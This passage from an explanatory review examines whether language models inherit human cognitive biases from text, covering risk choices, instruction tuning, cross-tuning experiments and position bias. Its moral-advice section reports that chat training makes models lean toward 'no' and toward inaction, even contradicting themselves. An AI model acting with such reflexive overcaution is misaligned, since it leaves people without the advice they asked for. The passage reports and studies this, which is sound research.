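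Describing a bias to the models did not always help them avoid it. For three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of the classic paper on how people misjudge gambles and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. The share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than with a prompt that only told the models to act as rational investors. The share of human-like answers was about 20 points higher, though that estimate is less certain. This fits the finding, described earlier, that GPT-4o became more averse to losses after it was given research on loss aversion.

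The 16 questions describe every option in words. People often learn the odds from repeated experience instead, and on such tasks they tend to neglect rare events. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant chose between two options 100 times and saw the results of both after every choice. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky one gave 1 point nine times out of ten but otherwise lost 10, so it lost 0.1 points per choice on average.

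People took the risky option in 71% of their choices, and the models took it in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and on how it received the history of earlier rounds. When the researchers reversed the payoffs, so that the risky option was slightly better on average, people chose it 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. On average, both people and models behaved as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did.

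The order of choices differed greatly between people and models. After a rare loss, nearly all the models avoided the risky option in the next round, but one round later they behaved as if the loss had never happened. People showed two patterns that the models did not. They were least affected by a rare event three rounds after it, then became more wary again, as if another one were due. A surprise also made them more likely to switch options, even when it had confirmed that their last choice was right.

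Horowitz and Plonsky compared these choices with the rule of picking whichever option would have paid more in the last round. The rule matched 67% of people's choices and 78% to 91% of the models'. Following it leads to neglect of rare events, because the last round usually didn't include one. The models could therefore show the human bias on average without having copied how people learn. Most studies report only averages, and would have counted this result as a match between models and people.

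### Larger and newer models

If pretraining on human text causes these biases, models that learn the text better should become more human-like in general. Bini and colleagues found this for preferences but not for beliefs. Compared with older models from the same companies, newer ones were 27 percentage points more likely to give the human-like answer to a preference question. On belief questions, they were 33 points less likely to give the human-like answer and 41 points more likely to give the rational one.

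Anthropic's and Google's models illustrate the two trends. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten belief questions right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Larger models showed similar trends to newer ones, but the increase in human-like preferences with size was not statistically significant. Most of the model sizes are also unofficial estimates.

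A forecasting task produced the same trend in beliefs. The models saw a chart of a random series and predicted its next values. People tend to assume that a high or low value will last longer than it does, and three smaller models made the same error. Three larger models were nearly accurate about the next value but made the error when predicting five steps ahead. They also made it for the next value when the researchers explained how the series worked, though this explanation had not affected people's forecasts.

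Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer models may have more human-like preferences partly because developers rely more on training with human feedback. They also suggest that newer models' beliefs may be more rational because more data and computing power help the models identify the true statistics. The study did not test either explanation. If both are right, pretraining on biased text explains little of either trend, because the preferences would come from human raters and the beliefs would come from learning the statistics accurately.

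The trend in preferences may also have ended. All 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, before reasoning models became common. Ge and colleagues later found that the wording of gains and losses did not affect reasoning models' choices between gambles.

Other studies disagree on the direction of change. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive errors seen in earlier models had disappeared in ChatGPT. On word problems, however, misleading wording lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 18 points and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 1. The Qwen3 models chose more one-sided tests when they reasoned, although they also found more of the rules.

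### Whether an inherited bias could be hidden

These results rule out the simplest version of the inheritance hypothesis, that a model trained on enough human text acquires all human biases. Models lack some well-documented human errors and share others only on average. Successive models from the same company can also differ from each other more than one would expect from inheritance alone.

A defender could limit the hypothesis to biases that show in language. The missing carry effect fits that version. But people make the two-cause errors on problems described entirely in words, so those errors count against it unless there is some reason why text would not reflect them. The neglect of rare events is a problem for the opposite reason, because people develop it through experience but models show it too, apparently by a different route. To avoid fitting the theory to the results, researchers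 would have to measure which biases appear in a corpus before they test the model.

Another reply is that models inherit these biases, but later training or greater ability masks them. A model might still lean toward the biased answer but correct it through calculation, much as GPT-5 might solve AND machines despite a prior that favors OR. If so, the bias should return when the correction becomes harder. Dettki and colleagues found something like this when they added irrelevant sentences to their problems. Many models then explained away less and more often let one cause affect their estimate of the other, and step-by-step reasoning largely reversed the drop in explaining away. But distraction can also cause errors in a model that inherited no bias, and the study had no human answers to these problems with the added sentences.

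The word problems are harder to reconcile with the idea that ability masks bias. Step-by-step reasoning made the models much more accurate overall, but it usually widened the accuracy gap between problems with consistent wording and those with misleading wording. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the gap grew from 5 points to 38. Part of that growth reflects the model's higher accuracy, because a model that solves only 16% of the easier problems can't show a gap of 38 points, but the reasoning did not remove the bias.

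Instruction training had mixed effects on the same problems. Opedal and colleagues compared five pairs of base and instruction-trained models. When the models answered directly, instruction training shrank the wording gap in four of the five pairs, including Llama 2 70B, where it fell from 8 points to 2. When the models reasoned step by step, instruction training widened the gap in four of the five pairs, and in Llama 2 70B it rose from 16 points to 21. A bias that later training hides under one kind of prompt can evidently still show up under another.

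Masking is therefore possible, but no result could count against inheritance if every bias that appears counts as inherited and every absent one as masked. The masking explanation is testable only if its defenders say where the hidden bias should be visible, most naturally in the base model, before later training could have covered it up.

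## Experiments separating pretraining from later training

If models acquire biases from pretraining text, base models should already have them. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions trained further on instructions or human feedback. On most tests, the base models showed hardly any bias, while the later versions showed a good deal.

### Biases that appeared after instruction training

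The study covered the certainty effect, belief bias and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is people's preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. In the neutral version of the test, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second version multiplies both chances by four, which makes the $3,000 certain. The $4,000 gamble has the higher expected value in both versions, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. Belief bias is the tendency, described earlier, to accept arguments with believable conclusions. In the decoy effect, people choosing between two products become more likely to pick one of them when a clearly worse version of it is added.

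The table gives the bias scores for the certainty effect and belief bias. Positive scores run in the human direction.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
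| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The decoy results were less consistent. Flan-T5 showed the human pattern when the decoy favored a cheaper product (0.20) and the opposite pattern when it favored a more expensive one (−0.18).

These results seemed to implicate post-training because both versions of a model share the same pretraining. Mistral 7B and its Instruct version, for example, differ only in instruction training, so the pretraining corpus alone can't explain why their scores differ.

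But a score near zero doesn't always mean sound judgment, because a model that ignores the question answers both versions alike and scores zero too. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also had more belief bias, perhaps because a believable conclusion can mislead only a model that has some grasp of the task. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. Base models tended to reply with more questions, so they compared the probabilities of the possible answers. For the other models, they used the answer the model wrote.

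One result suggests that this test can miss a bias in a base model. When the prompt began with examples of unrelated choices, such as a white shirt or a black one, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral Instruct's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether the biases begin in pretraining, in later training or in both.

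### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues tried to answer that question by swapping instruction data between models, a method they call cross-tuning. After the swap, a model's biases should change if they come from the instruction data and stay the same if they come from the base model.

The researchers needed two models with different biases and published training data, so they chose Google's T5-11B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B. T5 becomes more biased on all three measures in the table when trained on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. OLMo's usual instruction dataset is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. Training on it lowers OLMo's certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and its belief bias for valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, but raises its belief bias for invalid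 arguments from 0.00 to 0.53. Instruction training evidently doesn't always push a model toward the human pattern.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on its own instruction data three times, each time with a different random seed. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning adds.
2. They fine-tuned each base model on the other's data, again with three seeds. This made 12 models, three for each combination of base model and data.
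3. They measured 32 biases in every model. Thirty came from the benchmark that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) described in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which has the model make decisions as a manager. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias.
4. They combined each model's 32 scores into a bias vector, which places the model at a point in a 32-dimensional space, and asked whether the points grouped by base model or by instruction data.

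Changing only the random seed changed some biases a lot. OLMo's three runs on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight. T5's three runs on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed between runs. Differences in training text therefore can't explain why two models with the same pretraining and instruction data can end up with opposite biases.

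To reduce this noise, Itzhak and colleagues averaged the three runs and compared the averages with the original instruction-trained models. Across the biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The averages therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in the original OLMo's scores and a third in T5's (the squares of the correlations). For instance, the original Flan-T5 scored 0.86 on status quo bias, while the new versions averaged 0.19. Two shortcuts may have contributed to these mismatches. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

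### How closely biases follow the base model

The main measure of grouping was the silhouette score. For each model, a is its average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a grouping is the average of s over all the models. A score of 1 would mean that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score of 0 would mean that models are as close to the other group as to their own.

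| How the models are grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

A score of 0.104 means that a model was on average only about a tenth closer to models with the same base than to models with the other one, so the two groups overlap a lot. The effect was still statistically significant, and an algorithm free to divide the models into any two groups also scored 0.104. No grouping that was tried scored higher than grouping by base model, but most of the variation between models was unrelated to the base.

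When the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by instruction data 0.034. Both were significant, so the instruction data had some effect too. The averages for particular biases show both influences:

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
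| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias varied with the base model, and loss aversion varied with the instruction data. Each combination of base model and instruction data had only three runs, so chance may have affected any single result. In every combination, at least 13 of the 32 average bias scores were within 0.05 of zero, so the models showed no clear tendency in either direction on many of the biases.

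### What else differs between base models

T5 and OLMo differ in more than their corpora. OLMo learned to predict the next token, while T5 learned to restore missing stretches of text and uses one part of its network to process the input and another to write the output. The models also differ in size and in how they split text into tokens. Any of these differences could make biases follow the base model, so tracing a bias to pretraining does not establish that it came from human-written text.

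The grouping also measures how base models differ, while the inheritance hypothesis is mainly about what they should have in common. Both T5 and OLMo learned from huge amounts of English web text. If such text gave every model the same biases, the two would have had similar bias vectors, and grouping by base model would have worked no better than chance. The hypothesis still fits the result if the two corpora carry different biases, but the study did not measure the biases in either.

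The result also doesn't show that pretraining generally matters more than instruction data. The researchers compared two very different base models and two fairly ordinary instruction sets. With more similar base models, or an instruction set full of biased answers, the instruction data might have mattered more. Running each combination three times doesn't solve this problem, because all 12 models still come from only two base models.

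As a check, Itzhak and colleagues analyzed six models that other teams had built from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by training them on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These models also grouped by base model. This is useful evidence because Llama-2 and Mistral have similar designs and both learned to predict the next token, and the teams trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. But the developers of Llama-2 and Mistral have not published their corpora. All three Mistral models also came from a single source, which supplied none of the Llama-2 models, so differences in the teams' training methods could also have separated the groups.

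On their project page, Itzhak and colleagues go further than in their paper. They describe biases as "inherited from the pretraining phase" and say that fine-tuning surfaces them but does not introduce them. The fine-tuning claim is too broad, because they tested only instruction training, on models with at most 11 billion parameters. Developers now add several further training stages, and there is evidence that some of these introduce biases.

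### Biases in moral advice

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of how a language model can contradict itself. Someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The model answers no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1). In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. A second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models, unlike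 people, also leaned toward answering "no". Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither.

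A base model's lack of bias could mean only that it answers such questions haphazardly, as base GPT-3 did with the decoys. That explanation is less convincing for Centaur, which was fine-tuned to answer questions from experiments using the choices people made. If fine-tuning on human choices doesn't produce a strong omission bias and fine-tuning for chat does, the chat version's bias is unlikely to come from copying people.

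The comparison with the base model suggests that models do not inherit omission bias from human-written text. Chat training may instead produce it by teaching models to avoid recommending anything that could do harm, since doing nothing often looks like the cautious answer in a moral dilemma. Without that comparison, the bias would look inherited, because people have it too and models learn from text that people write.

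Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot "induced the biases documented in our paper". The abstract, which also appeared under the title *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), says only that the biases "likely arise" from such fine-tuning. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the comparison was within one model family. *OMIT the Action* (2026) adds that the original study measured omission bias with only 13 pairs of scenarios.

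The lean toward "no" may come from the word itself and its place in the list of options rather than from a moral attitude. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the effects of verdict, word and position by varying the wording, order and labels of the answers across 20 dilemmas and ten recent models. On a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull toward "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which the word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no clear preference for rejecting a proposal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored close to zero on the ordinary test but favored the affirmative verdict with neutral labels (+0.42).

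Habits like these are hard to trace to biased human reasoning. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instead tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

Chat training does not make models more human-like in general. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports researchers' recommendation to use base models, or models trained on behavioral data, to simulate people. Base models may therefore contain more information than chat models about how people choose, even if they don't show a particular bias when asked directly.

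### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence that a later stage of training can create a bias comes from a coin-flip experiment in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026). Models were given a message in which a user plans to flip a coin to decide between two requests, one harmless and one harmful. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Nothing in the message favors heads or tails, so the model should give each half the probability.

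Base models came close to this standard in all the families tested, but most chat models gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless request. The average probability of that result was 83% for the 14-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 2.5 and 54% for the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. Nguyen swapped the order of the requests and the sides of the coin, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the difference.

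OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from each stage of post-training, so Nguyen could see when the lean appeared. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was absent from the base model and after instruction training, but appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model two responses and trains it to make the better one more likely. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same kinds of stages and didn't acquire the lean. Its preference data paired strong and weak models' work on reasoning tasks, while the Instruct model's data consisted of ranked chat responses. The content of the preference data thus seems to matter more than the method.

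Nguyen's test avoids the main weakness of *Instructed to Bias* by comparing the same probabilities at the same point in the same text at every stage of training. It is a narrow test, though, because it measures the probabilities the model assigns to a user's words, not a judgment in the model's own replies. The result still looks a lot like wishful thinking, and anyone who had tested only the finished model could easily have attributed it to the same bias in human text.

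Other biases can survive every stage of post-training almost unchanged. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social stereotypes in the small model OLMo 2 1B, using pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference for either kind of sentence. The model scored 0.591 after instruction training, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 near the end of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Stereotypes are, however, a different kind of bias from errors in reasoning.

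The effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is less clear. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* compared two reasoning models with related models that answer directly. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, was 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.301 and 0.287 for the two Qwen3 models. Neither difference was statistically reliable. For the Claude and GPT models, the study only switched reasoning on and off, so it didn't test the effect of training. Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematical reasoning helped, but they tested models on gambles that can be solved by calculation, while the newer study used management decisions.

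Developers can also use reinforcement learning to target a bias directly. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) did this for the tendency to defer to authorities or majority opinion even when they are wrong. Models trained on examples of independent reasoning only imitated its phrases. They would write that popular opinion should not influence them, then give a wrong answer without any analysis. The paper traces the original tendency to pretraining, where models learn that experts and majorities are often reliable. If so, the models are applying an accurate lesson too widely, as in the shared-world explanation, rather than copying an error from people.

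### Whether a common source would leave a common trace

Researchers can look for a bias inside finished models instead of comparing stages of training. If two models learned the same bias from similar human text, one might expect them to represent it in similar ways. *CogBias* appears to provide evidence against this.

Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of prompts with the same question, one describing a mental shortcut as reliable and the other describing it as unreliable. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and subtracted the average for one kind of prompt from the average for the other. The difference is a direction in that model's internal space.

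The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.01, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Simple classifiers trained to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by a model's activations were right 97.8% of the time on the same model but 49.7% of the time on the other model, which is no better than guessing.

But these figures are weak evidence about where the biases came from. Each model starts pretraining from random values, so its internal coordinates are arbitrary. Comparing directions across models without aligning them is like comparing grid references from maps with different grids. Both models have 8,192 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√8,192, or 0.01. The directions for an ordinary concept, such as the French language, would probably look just as unrelated. A fair comparison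 would first align the two spaces, for example by running the same neutral sentences through both models and finding the rotation that best matches their activations, but Huang and colleagues report no such step.

The researchers found more similarity between the models when they used the directions to change the models' behavior. Subtracting a direction from the activations reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, and the effects of different settings correlated at 0.62 between the models. They suggest that the models share a "functional organization". But random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Directions for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the strength of the intervention, since a stronger intervention in almost any direction disrupts both models more.

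Another difficulty is that the prompts differ in whether they recommend a shortcut, so the directions may represent that advice rather than the model's own tendency to take the shortcut.

Even better-aligned measurements could not show on their own that a bias came from human-written text. Two models might represent a bias similarly because they have similar architectures, or because both learned the same accurate fact about the world. They might also learn the same bias from the same sentences but represent it differently.

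## Human-like biases in models trained without human prose

A model trained without examples of people's reasoning can't have copied their mistakes, so if it still shows a human-like bias, that bias can have another source. Researchers have looked for such biases in small models trained on equations, slot machines or lists of words, and in untrained networks.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

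Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes how people's choices between gambles depart from expected value. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, value each extra dollar less than the one before, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether training a language model to calculate expected values could produce this pattern.

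The researchers built Arithmetic-GPT, a language model with about 10 million parameters, and trained it to predict the next token in a million computer-generated equations. One example is 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, the calculation needed to compare a 79% chance of $30 with an 83% chance of $261. In one version of the data, all probabilities and amounts were equally common. In another, they were about as common as in everyday life, with many probabilities near 0 or 1 and many more small amounts than large ones. As a control, the researchers scrambled the plus and minus signs of the answers.

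Arithmetic-GPT completes equations and doesn't choose between gambles, so comparing it with people takes three steps:

1. The researchers write both options of a gambling problem as equations.
2. They record the model's embeddings (the 320 numbers in its last layer) for the first option, the second option and the difference between them.
3. They fit a regression that combines these numbers into a prediction of how many people chose each option.

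The table gives the results for choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 gambling problems. R² is the share of the variation in people's choices that the predictions account for. For the first column, the researchers fitted and tested the regression on the same problems. For the second, they tested it on problems they had not used to fit it.

| Basis of the prediction | R², same problems | R², held-back problems |
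|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic frequencies | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform frequencies | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic frequencies, scrambled signs | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the problems in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | not reported |
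| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | not reported |

The untrained model probably does better in the second column because the researchers used a different kind of regression there and calculated R² differently.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that biases in language models may come from the training task, the architecture and numerical reasoning, without human language. On the held-back problems, training on correct arithmetic raised R² by about 25 points over an untrained network. This supports part of their conclusion, because the model learned something from arithmetic that helps predict people's behavior.

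But the regression learned from human choices how to weight 960 numbers, so the bias could lie in the regression's weights instead of in the model. After training with realistic frequencies, Arithmetic-GPT itself gave the correct answer an average probability of 98% on new equations of the same kind. A program that used these answers to pick the better gamble would follow expected value almost perfectly. Llama 3 had a large gap between embeddings and behavior. Its embeddings accounted for 66.2% of the variation in people's choices, but its own choices accounted for only 14.2%.

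Realistic frequencies also add little to the predictions, 1.5 points in the first column and 1.3 in the second. They matter more in a separate analysis, in which the researchers compressed each number's embedding to a single value and plotted the results. With realistic frequencies, the plots resembled the curves of prospect theory. The best-fitting curve for probabilities had a parameter of 0.58, where 1 means no distortion and the classic estimate for people choosing between gains is 0.61. Losses counted 1.4 times as much as gains, compared with about 2.25 times in people. The other versions of the training data produced less human-like curves.

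A plausible reason is that the model had more practice with probabilities near 0 and 1 than with those in the middle. In the realistic data, about 60% of probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% in the uniform data. The model therefore has to tell 0.02 from 0.05 much more often than 0.50 from 0.53, and may learn to represent the middle of the scale less precisely.

These frequencies still reflect human behavior. Earlier researchers estimated how often different probabilities occur from English phrases that describe likelihood, and how often different amounts occur from payments out of UK bank accounts. The human-like curves therefore appear mainly in the version of the model whose data reflect what people talk about and buy. But no equation contained a person's mistaken judgment, so the experiment shows that frequencies alone can distort how a model represents numbers.

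### Agents that learn only from rewards

Another experiment avoids the regression problem because its models make choices themselves. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, first had Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, play slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They then fitted its choices with a standard formula from psychology:

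new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The best fit had a learning rate of 0.87 when the reward was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. If the model's estimate for a machine was 25 cents, a win would raise it to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. People show a weaker form of this optimism.

In two variations of the experiment, Claude also showed patterns that earlier experiments had found in people. When it saw what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news, so what it learned about each machine favored the choice it had made. When someone else had picked the machine, it learned equally from good and bad news.

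Schubert and colleagues then trained small agents from scratch on many choice tasks of this kind. The training included no text, and rewards were the only feedback, but the agents developed all three patterns.

This is good evidence that a human-like pattern of choice can arise without human text. It is less clear that the pattern is an error. This kind of training pushes agents toward the strategy that earns the most, and earlier simulations found that lopsided learning can be that strategy under some patterns of reward. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the optimism "may not be a bias after all". People, Claude and the agents could therefore have arrived at the same pattern because it works, as in the shared-world explanation.

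### Memory for the start and end of a list

People who hear a list of words usually remember the first and last ones better than those in the middle, so a graph of their recall against position is U-shaped. Psychologists call the advantage of early words the primacy effect and that of late words the recency effect. Uneven recall can lead to an error of judgment if a reader gives too little weight to evidence in the middle of a long document, but it is not itself an error of judgment.

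Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, found the same curve in GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. The model read up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, and then had to complete "Paul has a". It did best on facts near the start and end of the list. As in human memory, extra details about a fact made it easier to recall, new facts about the same people impaired recall more than meaningless filler did, and repeating the list helped more after a gap.

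Janik argued that the model had learned these effects from text, because people structure their writing to suit their own memories. Janik reasoned that a built-in preference for recent words should appear in models of every size, but the smallest model in the related Pythia family had no recency effect. Janik also pointed out that GPT-J's recall at first improved as filler separated the list from the question, whereas a preference for nearby words would have made it worse. Both arguments concern recency, so they provide little evidence about primacy. Janik noted that architecture and text could both contribute.

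Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, showed that models can develop the U-shaped curve without learning from human writing. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model from random starting values on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. There were three tasks:

- In free recall, the model had to write out the whole list in any order.
- In running span, it had to write out only the last few words, from one to seven of them.
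- In the combined task, it had to do both.

In free recall, the models recalled almost every word and usually began with the first. The running span task produced a recency effect. GPT-2 models trained on the combined task recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it tended to begin its answers at either end of the list. Lists of random symbols gave similar results in a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction, though the advantage for the ends of the list was again weaker in the Llama model.

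The recency effect follows from the design of the running-span task, because every trial required the last word but only one in seven required the seventh from the end. Primacy is more surprising, since free recall gives every position equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues found it in a recurrent network, which processes a list in order, but not in T5, which can process the whole list in both directions. They conclude that primacy requires both a task that covers the whole list and a model that processes it in one direction. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that direction explains the difference.

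Many language models also direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. This pattern is called an attention sink. When the researchers disrupted the layers with the strongest sinks, primacy disappeared and free recall got worse, but running span hardly changed.

These experiments don't refute Janik. Predicting real text also requires memory, because the next word usually depends on the last few sentences but sometimes on a name from the first page. If people write this way partly because of how human memory works, the recency effect in a model like GPT-J would still come from people. But the model would be adapting to how texts are organized, not copying human forgetting.

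### How architecture can favor certain positions

Causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, can make a transformer favor early positions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under this rule, adding layers to a network made only of attention layers shifts influence toward the first token.

An example with four tokens shows why. Suppose each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the fourth position is an even mixture of all four tokens. The next layer averages the four positions again, but each position now contains some of the first token. The table shows how much each original token contributes to the fourth position.

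| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Three layers with residual connections | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each token's own content past a layer. In the last row, half of each position's content comes through the residual connection and half comes from attention. The fourth token now keeps much of its influence, so influence across the positions is U-shaped.

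Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) worked out the general form of this correction in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Causal masking shifts influence toward early tokens, while residual connections and position signals that favor nearby tokens shift it toward recent ones. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles of influence by position was 0.09 for their version, compared with 0.62 for attention alone.

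Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured influence in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights, before any training, and found that the U-shape was already present. In Qwen2, it was almost unchanged without position signals and was still present in the fully trained version. Because the untrained networks had not learned from any text, this is the clearest case in which neither human reasoning nor human text can be the cause.

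But Chowdhury points out that influence is not the same as recall. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, small networks trained on data that favored no position tended to do better when the answer came early, and this effect grew with the number of layers. Their accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favored the first and last positions. The smallest Pythia model also has residual connections but shows no recency effect. The architecture therefore seems to give models an initial bias toward certain positions, and training determines how much of that bias appears in their answers.

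### Errors from predicting likely text

Models that do learn from human text can also make errors that don't appear in that text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict text should be better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even when a task has only one right answer, regardless of how likely that answer is.

"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable series of words. When asked to reverse the order of words in a list, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. It also did worse on rare versions of a task. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from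 the beginning" when the shift was 13, which is common online. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a model estimates that the letters in a coded message favor the right sentence over a wrong one by three to one. If the wrong sentence is ten times as common in text, the overall odds are ten to three in favor of the wrong sentence, and the model gives the wrong answer. A model that decoded perfectly would not make this error, because the letters would rule out every other sentence.

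Most of these failures look nothing like human ones, since a person who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12. But the same preference for likely text would look like a human bias if the likely answer were also the one people wrongly favor, as it may be in belief bias.

The effect persisted when developers began to train models for reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model was much more accurate overall and did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, unless the researchers made the problems harder. But on the ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote longer reasoning when the right answer was improbable. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so the gap may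 be smaller now.

### Probability estimates that don't add up

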